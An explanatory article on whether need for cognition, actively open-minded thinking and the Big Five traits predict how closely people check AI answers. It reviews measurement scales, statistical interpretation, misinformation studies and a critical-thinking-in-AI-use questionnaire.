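# Need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking and the Big Five as predictors of critical engagement with AI

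## The traits, how they are measured, and what counts as scrutinising an AI answer

Psychologists have long studied why some people examine information more closely than others. Much of that work draws on need for cognition (how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking), actively open-minded thinking (the disposition to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and revise them in response) and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Researchers have begun to test whether the same traits predict who examines an AI system's answer before relying on it.

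Two colleagues ask a chatbot how much notice a tenant must give before moving out, and both get the same fluent, confident, wrong answer. One looks up the tenancy law, while the other writes the notice letter without checking. The difference may have nothing to do with personality, since the one who checked may know something about housing law, have more to lose or simply have more time. But if personality plays a part, somebody who knew both people's questionnaire scores beforehand should be able to guess correctly, more often than chance, which of them would check. Finding out how much more often requires a measure of each trait and a measure of checking, and neither is straightforward.

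### Need for cognition

The term "need for cognition" goes back to the 1950s, but the American psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty developed the modern questionnaire. In 1982 they wrote 45 statements about thinking and kept the 34 that separated university teachers from assembly-line workers, two groups that also differ in schooling and income. *The efficient assessment of need for cognition* (Cacioppo, Petty and Kao, 1984) introduced an 18-item form, which became the standard version. It correlates with the original 34 items at .95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

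People rate each statement from 1 ("extremely uncharacteristic of me") to 5 ("extremely characteristic of me"). One statement expresses a preference for hard and important intellectual work over work that is somewhat important but needs little thought. Another describes anticipating and avoiding situations that will demand deep thinking. This second item is reverse-scored, meaning that agreeing with it lowers the score.

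The 18-item need for cognition scale takes an average of 115 seconds to complete, which is long for one measure in a survey with several. In *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) therefore gave the 18 items to 821 Americans and 476 Britons and kept the six that best distinguished people at different levels of the trait. The six items take an average of 43 seconds. Scores on them correlate with scores on all 18 at .96 in the American sample and .93 in the British one. These correlations are inflated because the six items are part of the 18, and correcting for this lowers them to .85 and .77.

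Some researchers use only five items, which saves a few more seconds but raises the question of whether anyone has compared those five with the full scale. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues illustrate the risk with a large replication project whose researchers chose their own six items and failed to reproduce a classic finding about need for cognition and the persuasive force of strong arguments. Other researchers then showed that the finding does appear with the 18-item form. So when an AI study uses a home-made short form and finds no effect, that is weak evidence that the trait makes no difference.

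### Actively open-minded thinking

The psychologist Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking in the 1980s, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale for it in 1997. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) recount in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* that the scale grew to 41 items, many of them from existing questionnaires on dogmatism, openness and black-and-white thinking. They now describe that version as a conceptual amalgam. A 30-item version followed, and they currently recommend a 13-item scale, on which people rate their agreement on six points with no neutral option.

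Typical items are "People should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information" and the reverse-scored "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Other items, such as the reverse-scored "Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom", concern the pace of thinking. Stanovich and Toplak report a reliability of .84 for the scale. This is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the items are related and normally lies between 0 and 1. A value of .84 is easily high enough for research.

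Small changes in wording can affect what an actively open-minded thinking scale measures. Older items referred to revising "beliefs", and Stanovich and Toplak came to suspect that religious respondents took the word to mean their faith, while secular respondents thought of something easier to give up. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between the scale and religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20. An AI study that uses an older short form with many "belief" items may therefore measure religiosity as well as open-mindedness.

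Another difficulty is that nearly all the items are about how people *should* think. UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, a guide to a related 11-item version, states that the scale measures whether people believe that this way of thinking is good, and "is not a measure of thinking itself". A person can sincerely approve of changing their mind but hardly ever do it. People can also adjust their answers to make a good impression. *Development and Initial Validation of a Situational Judgment Test* offers an alternative in which people respond to realistic scenarios from everyday decision-making, but the questionnaires remain much more common.

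### The Big Five

Psychologists arrived at the Big Five in two ways. Some analysed the words people use to describe themselves and each other, and found that the descriptions fall into about five clusters. For instance, people tend to describe the same friends as both organised and reliable. Others analysed personality questionnaires and found much the same five dimensions. The model describes how people differ in general and is not based on a theory of thinking, so researchers have to find out whether its traits are linked to checking AI answers. The definitions of need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking already partly imply such a link.

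The most relevant questionnaire here is the BFI-2-XS, an extra-short form of the Big Five Inventory–2 by Christopher Soto and Oliver John. It has 15 items, three per trait, and people rate each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The trait definitions below follow Macmillan's *The Big Five Traits*, and the items come from a copy of the questionnaire at UC San Diego.

| Trait | What it means | Sample item |
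|---|---|---|
| Openness | Leaning towards a complex inner life and varied experience | "Is fascinated by art, music, or literature" |
| Conscientiousness | Controlling impulses and following social rules | "Is reliable, can always be counted on" |
| Extraversion | Approaching people and the world with energy | "Is full of energy" |
| Agreeableness | Warm, helpful behaviour towards others | "Is sometimes rude to others" (reverse-scored) |
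| Neuroticism | Proneness to negative emotions | "Worries a lot" |

Soto and John call neuroticism "Negative Emotionality" and openness "Open-Mindedness". The second label is easily confused with actively open-minded thinking, but the three openness items in the BFI-2-XS cover art, originality and interest in abstract ideas, and none concerns evidence or changing one's mind. Only the item on abstract ideas comes close to intellectual curiosity, so the total openness score could miss a link between curiosity and checking AI answers. The inventory's home page, Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, advises most researchers to use the full 60 items because they measure the traits more reliably and validly.

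### How to read a correlation

Most findings about these traits are correlations, written *r*, which range from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance (the differences between people) in one measure that the other accounts for. For example, if need for cognition and checking AI answers correlate at .20, need for cognition accounts for 4% of the variance in checking (.20 × .20 = .04).

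The four per cent figure is easier to judge when converted into a split between people above and below average. If both scores follow the usual bell curve, the share of people above average on the trait who are also above average at checking is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. For *r* = .20 this comes to 56%, so 56 of every 100 people with above-average need for cognition would be above-average checkers, compared with 44 of every 100 people with below-average need for cognition. The same formula applies to the two colleagues. Choosing the one with the higher score would correctly identify who checks more 56 times in 100.

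| Correlation | Variance in common | Above-average checkers among people high on the trait | Among people low on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | 53% | 47% |
| .20 | 4% | 56% | 44% |
| .30 | 9% | 60% | 40% |
| .45 | 20% | 65% | 35% |

(Textbooks often turn *r* = .20 into a split of 60 to 40, by adding half the correlation to 50% and subtracting it. That is exact when both measures are yes-or-no splits down the middle. For graded scores it is too generous.)

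Any single figure calls for caution, partly because results vary by chance from sample to sample. A correlation of .20 in a sample of 100 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to about .38. In a sample of 1,000, even a correlation of .07 is statistically significant by the usual test, but it is too small to help much in predicting what anyone will do.

Noisy measurement, by contrast, makes real relations look weaker. The expected observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a three-item trait scale has a reliability of .60 and a measure of checking has a reliability of .80, a true correlation of .30 will appear as about .21. This especially affects the Big Five in studies that use 15 items, and it puts openness at a slight disadvantage when a very short openness scale is compared with a long need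 for cognition scale.

### Overlap among the traits, and the difference from ability

Need for cognition and openness overlap. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of .45 between their six-item need for cognition scale and a measure of openness in 299 British adults, and cite an earlier figure of .37 for the 18-item form. The two traits therefore share 14% to 20% of their variance, which is enough to expect similar results in many studies but far too little to treat them as one trait. Reviewing older work, they also note that people high in need for cognition tend to be less neurotic and less dogmatic, and that need for cognition is unrelated to sociability.

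How much actively open-minded thinking overlaps with the other traits depends on the version of the scale. Stanovich and West's 1997 questionnaire included whole sets of openness items, so its correlation with openness came partly from those items. Stanovich and Toplak have since removed them. They also dropped items such as "I enjoy working on 'mind-twister'-type puzzles", which belong more to need for cognition, and others on which conservative or religious respondents could hardly score well. The resulting 13-item scale has no items about enjoying thought. Its items against quick decisions and trusting intuition are still close to need for cognition, so some correlation between the two is to be expected. But a person can have one trait without the other, as a chess enthusiast may who loves hard problems but never gives up an opinion.

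Overlap between traits affects how to interpret a regression, a statistical method that estimates each trait's contribution while holding the others constant. If need for cognition and openness are correlated and a researcher includes both, the estimate for each reflects only what it predicts beyond the other. Openness can then seem irrelevant in one study and important in another merely because the second study left out need for cognition.

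These traits are all dispositions, or inclinations, which psychologists distinguish from the ability to think well. Ability includes working memory and the other capacities behind IQ scores. Stanovich and Toplak give the example of people who can define "control group" correctly on a test but don't think of the idea when a problem requires it but doesn't mention it. They have the skill but lack the inclination to use it. A stronger disposition is not always better, because someone who reflected without limit would never decide anything, and a chatbot user who verified every sentence would save no time by asking.

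The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and test-takers must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The obvious answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5. The test reflects both ability and disposition, because getting the problem right takes a little arithmetic and a willingness to doubt one's first idea. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues treat it as a measure of ability and found that it correlates with need for cognition at .26, in line with earlier figures between .22 and .28. The two measures therefore share only about 7% of their variance, so a person who is eager to examine an AI answer may still fail to see what is wrong with it.

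### What counts as scrutiny

Studies also need to measure how people check AI answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) distinguish two errors. Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance is rejecting or needlessly "correcting" a right one. A person who avoids both shows discrimination, in the statistical sense of telling right answers from wrong ones.

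An example shows why researchers need to measure both kinds of error. An AI system gives 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong. Amy accepts all of them, Rob rejects all of them, and Sam tries to sort them and does fairly well. A simple score for discrimination is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | Underreliance | Discrimination |
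|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy (accepts all) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Rob (rejects all) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Sam (sorts) | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 20% | 60 points |

Amy and Rob behaved in opposite ways, but each judged 10 of the 20 answers correctly, and both could have done so without reading any of them. If the experiment had contained only the 10 wrong answers, Rob would have had a perfect record and Sam would have made two mistakes, so Rob's blanket distrust would have looked like the closest scrutiny of the three. If people high in some trait accept fewer wrong answers in an experiment of that design, they may be examining the answers better or they may simply dislike AI, and researchers could not tell which from the data.

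Studies can mistake a general reluctance to accept AI answers for careful scrutiny of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with cognitive forcing functions, steps in an interface that make users think before they can accept an AI's output. The steps reduced acceptance of right answers as well as wrong ones, so part of the apparent gain in care was just lower acceptance overall. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment to guard against this confusion. After filling in the six-item need for cognition form and the 13-item actively open-minded thinking scale, 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three with a planted error and two without.

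Counting correct judgements overall does not solve the problem, because the count depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right 90 times in 100, Amy, who accepts everything, now scores 90. Sam, with the same skill as before, accepts 72 of the 90 right answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones, for a score of 80. Amy scores higher even though only Sam is exercising any judgement. As chatbots improve, researchers who look only at the final score will find it harder to tell who is paying attention.

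Discrimination is a result, and measuring it reveals little about how a person got there. Sam may have looked things up or may happen to know the subject. Amy may have barely glanced at the answers, which would be a case of what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, or she may have read each one carefully and found it convincing. Verification means comparing an AI answer with something other than that answer, and to study it, researchers have to record what people do or ask them about it. Asking is cheaper, and *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) presents a 13-item questionnaire for doing so, the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale. The weakness of any such questionnaire is that people who think of themselves as careful will say that they check, whether or not they do.

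Avoiding AI also makes scrutiny harder to measure. People who never use a chatbot never accept a wrong answer from one, so they can look cautious in a survey of AI habits even though they haven't examined any answers.

### How to read an odds ratio

Researchers usually report an odds ratio instead of a correlation when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a person accepted a particular wrong answer. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of all people with average need for cognition accept a wrong answer, their odds of accepting it are 1. An odds ratio of 0.70 for need for cognition means that each step up the scale multiplies the odds of acceptance by 0.70. A ratio of 1 means no relation, and a ratio above 1 means that acceptance becomes more common as the trait rises.

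The step is often one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. At one step above average, the odds of accepting the wrong answer are 0.70, so the share of people who accept it is 0.70/1.70, or 41%. At two steps above, the odds are 0.49 and the share is 33%. At one step below average, the share is 59%.

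The share fell from 50% to 41%, a drop of 9 percentage points, or a little under a fifth, so the odds ratio of 0.70 does not mean "30% less likely" here. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the starting share. The same odds ratio lowers the share to 86% for a very persuasive wrong answer that 90% of average people accept, and to 7% for a clumsy one that 10% accept.

Differences in units can also mislead readers. Some researchers report effects per standard deviation and others per point on the questionnaire's scale. If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, an odds ratio of 0.70 per standard deviation is equivalent to one of 0.60 per point.

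## What theory and research before chatbots predict

Decades before today's chatbots, psychologists were studying when people examine a claim and when they accept it unchecked. Their theories give reasons to expect a link between personality and checking, though for several traits there are reasons to expect both more checking and less. Older experiments with reasoning tests, news headlines and guessing games give a rough idea of how strong such links are.

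### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (Type 1) from slow, analytic thinking (Type 2). Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory adds AI as a third system. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the two colleagues that a tenant must give one month's notice. The sentence is clear and sounds plausible, so a reader intuitively believes it. They will keep believing it unless something makes them stop and think, and even then they need enough knowledge and skill to find the mistake. Disposition should therefore mainly affect whether people start to deliberate, while ability should mainly affect whether they succeed once they do.

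Research on news gives this account some support. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether headlines were true or false. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling the two apart. This was the largest effect on discrimination in the main analysis (0.66 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.81), while formal education had no credible effect. High scorers also leaned towards answering "false" whatever the headline, so part of their success with false headlines was general caution.

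But people who do well on the test may simply know more. If they judge headlines better because they stop and think about each one, hurrying them should shrink their advantage. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that hurrying people made them worse at the task, but hardly changed the advantage of high scorers (it was 0.30 without time pressure, and time pressure changed it by −0.04). So reflective people may owe much of their success to better knowledge or better first impressions. Checking also need not be slow and effortful. Lau and colleagues point out that it can become a routine, in which case someone who doesn't enjoy thinking could still check reliably.

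### Motivation, ability and the cues that replace them

In the heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken published in 1980, people judge a message in one of two ways. Heuristic processing relies on simple cues, such as how smoothly the message reads, how expert its source seems and how many others agree. Systematic processing means weighing the content, which people do only when they have both the motivation and the ability.

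If users need both knowledge and motivation to catch an error, a trait can have a large effect on effort but a tiny effect on the number of mistakes caught. Suppose that 40% of users know enough to spot a particular error, that 50% are motivated to look for one, and that knowledge and motivation are unrelated. Then 20% will find the error (.40 × .50). Among people with a trait that raises the motivated share to 70%, 28% will find it. If the error is harder and only 10% know enough, the same rise in motivation increases the share who find it from 5% to 7%.

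AI answers come with many of the cues that heuristic processing relies on. Lau and colleagues observe that the answers are fluent and assertive and appear in a clean interface that suggests credibility, and readers can take all of these as signs that the content is right. The best evidence that ease of reading has this effect comes from studies of familiarity, because people process familiar text more easily and seem to mistake the ease for truth. In the six studies that asked participants whether they recognised each headline, Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to call familiar headlines true (an effect of 1.03, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.34). Familiarity had no credible effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones. If polished AI prose has a similar effect, it will make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. This is an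 extrapolation, since a freshly written answer is easy to read but not familiar.

### Vigilance towards the source and the content

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still casually watch where they are going. On this view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, so a person can trust a source and still be vigilant.

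Part of this vigilance is judging whether a source is both competent and well-meaning. Judging this topic by topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. In a 2006 experiment by Willis and Todorov, which Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at .73 with ratings made without a time limit.

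Sperber and colleagues note that a person who asserts something normally claims enough authority for the listener to accept it on trust. People have a reason to be careful about claiming such authority, because repeatedly misleading the same listeners damages their reputation. An AI answer can sound just as authoritative, but readers may be unable to judge from its tone whether it is right.

Vigilance towards content happens as part of understanding a statement. To make sense of the statement, a listener brings to mind a few related beliefs, and a clash with one of them is a warning that takes little effort to notice. A listener who distrusts the source will then reject the statement. One who trusts the source and holds the old belief loosely will give up that belief. Only a listener who is confident of both the source and the old belief has to stop and think.

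Chatbot users will often not get this warning, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. A colleague who has never read any tenancy law has no belief that "one month" could contradict. In such cases, people will check an answer only if they doubt the source, check out of habit or enjoy looking into things, and personality might influence whether they do.

### What to expect from each trait

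Most of the traits allow rival predictions. The table combines what the theories imply with what the trait definitions suggest.

| Trait | Why people high in it might check more | Why they might check less, or gain little |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | They enjoy the effort that careful processing takes | They may argue themselves into an answer instead of looking it up |
| Actively open-minded thinking | They look for evidence against a claim before settling on it | They may give up a correct view of their own when the AI contradicts it |
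| Openness | Curiosity takes them to other sources | Curiosity about AI may make them keen users, and a love of art does nothing for checking |
| Conscientiousness | Checking is part of doing a job properly | The AI answer gets the job finished |
| Extraversion | They may ask other people | They may decide quickly and move on |
| Agreeableness | They care whether a mistake would hurt someone | They give the source the benefit of the doubt |
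| Neuroticism | Worry about mistakes keeps them alert | Worry makes them avoid the tool, which leaves nothing to check |

Need for cognition has the most direct support, since it supplies the motivation that Chaiken's model requires. But thinking more does not always improve judgment. Sperber and colleagues argue that people reason largely to persuade others, which would explain why they tend to find arguments for what they already believe. In line with this, Sultan and colleagues found that the tendency to believe headlines that suited one's politics was slightly stronger among high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test. This bias should matter less for a question like the tenant's notice, on which few people have strong views.

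The predicted effect of actively open-minded thinking depends on whether the user or the AI was right initially. People score higher on the scale if they are willing to revise their own conclusions, and a confident AI answer looks like a good reason to do so. That willingness will help users who start out wrong, but it may also lead users to abandon a correct answer. Experimenters can separate the two cases by asking people for their own answers before showing them the AI's.

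The prediction for conscientiousness depends largely on what people take the task to be. If an employer asks for verified figures, dutiful and efficient workers will both check them, because the work isn't finished until they have. The predictions for the two differ only when nobody has asked for verification. For neuroticism, avoidance may again be mistaken for vigilance. Research on mood doesn't settle the matter. Lau and colleagues cite evidence that a bad mood makes people less gullible, but other work links reliance on emotion to belief in false news, and a passing mood also differs from a lasting trait.

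### Critical-thinking tests and news headlines

Openness is the only Big Five trait that consistently predicts higher scores on critical-thinking tests, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite studies by Clifford and colleagues in 2004, Ku and Ho in 2010, and Acevedo and Hess in 2022. The finding fits the curiosity prediction, but it may not carry over to AI use. Critical-thinking tests typically give the reader the argument and its evidence, whereas the reasoning behind an AI answer is largely hidden, so checking it usually means consulting other sources. People taking a test also know that they are supposed to be critical.

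Judging a news headline is more like judging an AI answer, because the reader has to decide whether a short, plausible statement is true. In *Personality factors and self-reported political news consumption predict susceptibility*, Calvillo, Garcia and colleagues (2021) asked 353 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines on a four-point scale. They measured discernment as the average rating of true headlines minus the average rating of false ones. Openness correlated with discernment at .36, agreeableness at .22 and conscientiousness at .15. A correlation of .36 is fairly strong for a personality trait. By the formula in the previous section, it means that 62 of every 100 people above average in openness were also above average in discernment.

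Agreeable and conscientious people did better because they believed the false headlines less, while rating the true ones about the same as everyone else did. Rob, by contrast, habitually rejects everything. More open people believed the false headlines less and the true ones more. Calvillo and colleagues had predicted that agreeable people would be easier to fool.

The result for extraversion depends on the method of analysis. Its simple correlation with discernment was −.05, close to zero. But in a regression with all five traits, political ideology and hours of news, each extra point of extraversion went with a drop of 0.13 in discernment, which averaged 0.54. The extraverts in the sample also tended to be more open and more conscientious, which went with better discernment and hid the negative relation. So extraverts did worse than introverts who were equally open and conscientious, but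 knowing only that someone is an extravert wouldn't help predict how well they judge headlines.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, found almost none of this. In their first study, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines, and in the second, 222 Americans and Britons judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Half of the items in each study were true. The researchers used signal detection theory, a standard method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. It starts from the share of true items that a person calls true (*H*, for hits) and the share of false items that the person calls true (*FA*, for false alarms):

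- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)
- threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who judges 84% of true items and 16% of false items to be true has a sensitivity of about 2 and a threshold of 0. A positive threshold means a tendency to say "false". In the political study, people on average judged 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones to be true, which gives a poor sensitivity of about 0.48 and a threshold of about 0.34. Rob has a very high threshold and no sensitivity.

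| Trait | Calvillo and colleagues: discernment | Hubeny and colleagues: sensitivity, politics | Hubeny and colleagues: sensitivity, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | not measured | .28 | .37 |
| Openness | .36 | .03 | −.02 |
| Conscientiousness | .15 | −.05 | −.10 |
| Extraversion | −.05 | −.10 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | .22 | −.03 | .08 |
| Neuroticism | −.04 | −.02 | −.06 |

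The gap for openness is too large to be due to chance. With samples of these sizes, the .36 is compatible with true values from about .27 to .45, and the .03 with values from about −.09 to .15. Both teams used a 30-item Big Five questionnaire, so a poorer scale doesn't explain the gap. Political ideology doesn't explain it either, since openness still predicted discernment when Calvillo and colleagues held ideology constant. The choice of headlines may be part of the explanation. All of Calvillo and colleagues' true headlines came from the American broadcaster NPR, and open people might have found these easier to recognise or more congenial. Openness did not consistently predict good judgement across different sets of claims.

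Actively open-minded thinking correlated with sensitivity at .28 and .37 on two quite different topics, which are among the stronger results in this literature. It had no dependable relation with the threshold, so open-minded people were better judges and not just harder to convince. But Hubeny and colleagues found that most of the relation with sensitivity was explained by a general factor that actively open-minded thinking shares with cognitive reflection, low belief in conspiracies and low susceptibility to profound-sounding nonsense, so it is hard to credit open-mindedness alone. Experiments could help isolate its effect. PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* describes two studies in which a short intervention raised actively open-minded thinking and, apparently by doing so, improved people's ability to tell true news from false. The evidence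 for that pathway comes from a statistical model, which can't rule out that the intervention helped in some other way.

How actively open-minded thinking helps is also in dispute. Its advocates present it as a remedy for myside bias, the tendency to believe what suits one's existing opinions. In *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, a study of 2,622 Americans, Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues concluded that myside bias and partisanship are better than analytic thinking at explaining who believes misinformation. Yet in the two studies by Hubeny and colleagues, open-minded people were better at telling true from false for some reason other than reduced myside bias, since they were not reliably less biased towards their own side.

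### The disagreement over conscientiousness and extraversion

Other studies of headlines don't resolve the conflict. *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2025) reviews them before testing whether language models can imitate human results. Peter and colleagues used a different personality model and, like Calvillo and colleagues, found that less conscientious people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested 500 people in Singapore and found that conscientious people believed false headlines less, but they showed only false headlines, so someone who disbelieved everything would have scored perfectly. Sindermann and colleagues found no relation in 530 Germans, nor did Buchanan and colleagues in 172 Britons.

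All these studies measured judgement, which may limit what they show about behaviour such as sharing a claim or looking up an answer. Hubeny and colleagues cite research in which less conscientious people shared more of everything, true or false. Conscientiousness could well have more influence on whether people check a claim than on how well they judge it by reading. If so, headline studies would underestimate it as a predictor of verification.

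The results for extraversion are more consistent but very weak. Sindermann and colleagues found a small negative relation with discernment, and in Singapore extraverts believed more of the false headlines. The three simple correlations in the table are all negative, and their average, weighted by sample size, is −.08, which is less than 1% of the variance. Even if extraverts are slightly worse at judging headlines, the difference is too small to predict who will accept a wrong AI answer.

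### Searching for information

None of the headline studies shows who looks for more evidence. Calvillo and colleagues had 526 people finish their study but excluded 173 who admitted to looking up headlines, answering at random or answering without reading. This was sensible for measuring judgement, but it removed people who had checked the headlines along with those who had answered carelessly.

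Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, directly measured how much people searched for information. They showed 183 people a screen of scattered objects, such as balls in four colours, for four seconds at a time and asked which kind was most common. People could look as often as they liked before answering, and looked 5.7 times on average. Those who looked more often were more accurate. Actively open-minded thinking predicted both more looks and greater accuracy, and the extra looks explained most of its association with accuracy.

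In a second study with 220 people, the researchers fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight, and actively open-minded thinking no longer predicted accuracy. So the open-minded people in the first study did better because they took more looks, not because they were better at using what they saw.

Need for cognition, by contrast, predicted neither searching nor accuracy in the first study. This counts against the idea that people who enjoy thinking will also collect more evidence, and a person can indeed enjoy thinking about an answer without consulting another source. The result is not decisive, because the two traits correlated at .36 and the study used stepwise regression, which keeps the strongest predictor and tends to drop others that overlap with it. Counting balls is also dull and offers little to someone who likes hard problems.

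The third study suggests that more searching does not always help. Two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an earlier season, and could request facts about the teams before each prediction. The team with the better record won six of the games, and the underdog won four. People who requested more facts did better on the six expected results (a correlation of .31) but much worse on the four upsets (−.50), because the facts favored the wrong team. Open-minded people again requested more facts. They tended to do worse than others on the upsets, although this result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .07).

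A chatbot user can end up in the same position, although Haran and colleagues did not study AI. Someone who asks the same system five follow-up questions may get five consistent replies that all contain the same mistake. That person has searched more without verifying anything, because none of the replies is independent of the first answer.

### How judging a headline differs from judging an answer one has asked for

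In headline experiments, researchers ask participants to judge every headline. This instruction supplies some of the motivation that Chaiken's model requires, even for people who would never have questioned the headline on their own. Chatbot users get no such instruction, so traits that affect whether people begin to doubt could matter more in ordinary AI use than headline studies suggest.

People also care more about answers they have requested. In the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues taught people invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and told them after each one whether it was true or false. People who were distracted while being told this later tended to remember false statements as true, and Gilbert concluded that people believe a statement first and doubt it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that nothing follows for anyone if a Monishna is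 not a star, so participants had no reason to put effort into the statement. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that would matter if they were false, and the automatic belief disappeared. By the same reasoning, a tenant who asks about their own notice period should be more vigilant about the answer than a paid volunteer is about the thirtieth headline in a survey.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. A reader can reject a headline and move on, but someone who rejects a chatbot's answer still has to find another answer or do the work themselves. Readers of political news usually have opinions that a false headline can contradict, but people asking about an unfamiliar subject have little to compare the answer with. Sultan and colleagues found that people told true headlines from false ones better when they could see each headline's source (an effect of 0.44),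 but knowing which chatbot gave an answer doesn't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

In most headline experiments, about half the headlines are false, so a skeptical reader soon finds one. With an AI system that is right 90% of the time, a user who checks every answer will find one mistake for every nine correct answers. Conscientious people might disagree about whether that much checking is diligent or a waste of time.

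## The Critical Thinking in AI Use questionnaire and its personality correlates

Lau and colleagues asked people directly how they use AI, because tasks using headlines and guessing games reveal little about who checks a chatbot's answers. Over five studies, they developed the 13-item Critical Thinking in AI Use scale and compared scores on it with need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking and all of the Big Five. In a sixth study, they compared scores with performance on a fact-checking task. They posted the work in December 2025, and *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* published the final version in 2026.

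People who reported more critical thinking about AI on the questionnaire tended to be more open and more extraverted, but not noticeably more conscientious. This would be surprising if it also held for actual checking, since checking seems like something conscientious people would do. How surprising the result is depends on what the questionnaire's 13 statements cover.

### From 90 statements to 13

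Lau and colleagues began with three components: verifying AI output, wanting to understand how AI works, and reflecting on the wider effects of using it. They added scepticism and openness in case these turned out to be separate components, and wrote 18 statements for each of the five. They adapted many of the 90 statements from three older questionnaires on general critical thinking. For example, Sosu's 2013 Critical Thinking Disposition Scale includes "I usually check the credibility of the source of information before making judgements", which they adapted into a statement about checking the sources of AI-generated information before fully relying on it.

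Three senior members of the team cut the 90 statements to 30. Student research assistants then guessed which component each statement belonged to. In the first round, 16 of the 30 failed because too few students chose the intended component. The team reworded statements and repeated the exercise until only three failed, then dropped those three.

In Study 2, 270 American adults rated the remaining 27 statements. The researchers used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They settled on three groups, none of which was scepticism or openness. Removing statements that fitted badly left 13. The removed statements included one about looking at things in more than one way before agreeing with the AI, which is close to actively open-minded thinking, and one about staying sceptical of AI information until sure of its accuracy.

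People taking the final version think about how they usually use AI tools and rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Part | Items | Sample item | Cronbach's alpha (Study 3) | Retest correlation, one week | Retest correlation, two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 | "I try to check whether AI content is reliable" | .89 | .75 | .66 |
| Motivation to understand AI | 4 | "I try to understand why AI gives different answers" | .90 | .63 | .63 |
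| Reflection on responsible AI | 4 | "I sometimes think about how using AI might affect the environment" | .80 | .70 | .61 |
| Whole scale | 13 | | .88 | .70 | .65 |

In Study 3, with 376 American adults, the three parts correlated with each other at .45 to .49. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign of a general factor that all three share. It accounts for 53% of the variance in verification, 44% in motivation and 46% in reflection. They found the same structure in men and women, and again in Study 4 with 290 people.

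So about half of the variation in verification scores is unrelated to the other two parts. The total score hides this because it is an equal average of all three. Suppose one of the two colleagues with the tenancy question checks every answer but has no interest in how chatbots work or how they affect society. She scores 5 on verification and 2 on each of the other parts, for a total of 3.0. Her colleague rarely checks anything but reads a lot about AI and worries about its ethics. He scores 2 on verification and 4 on each of the other parts, for a total of 3.3. He therefore counts as the more critical user, although she is the one who would have looked up the notice period.

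### What people agree to when they say that they check

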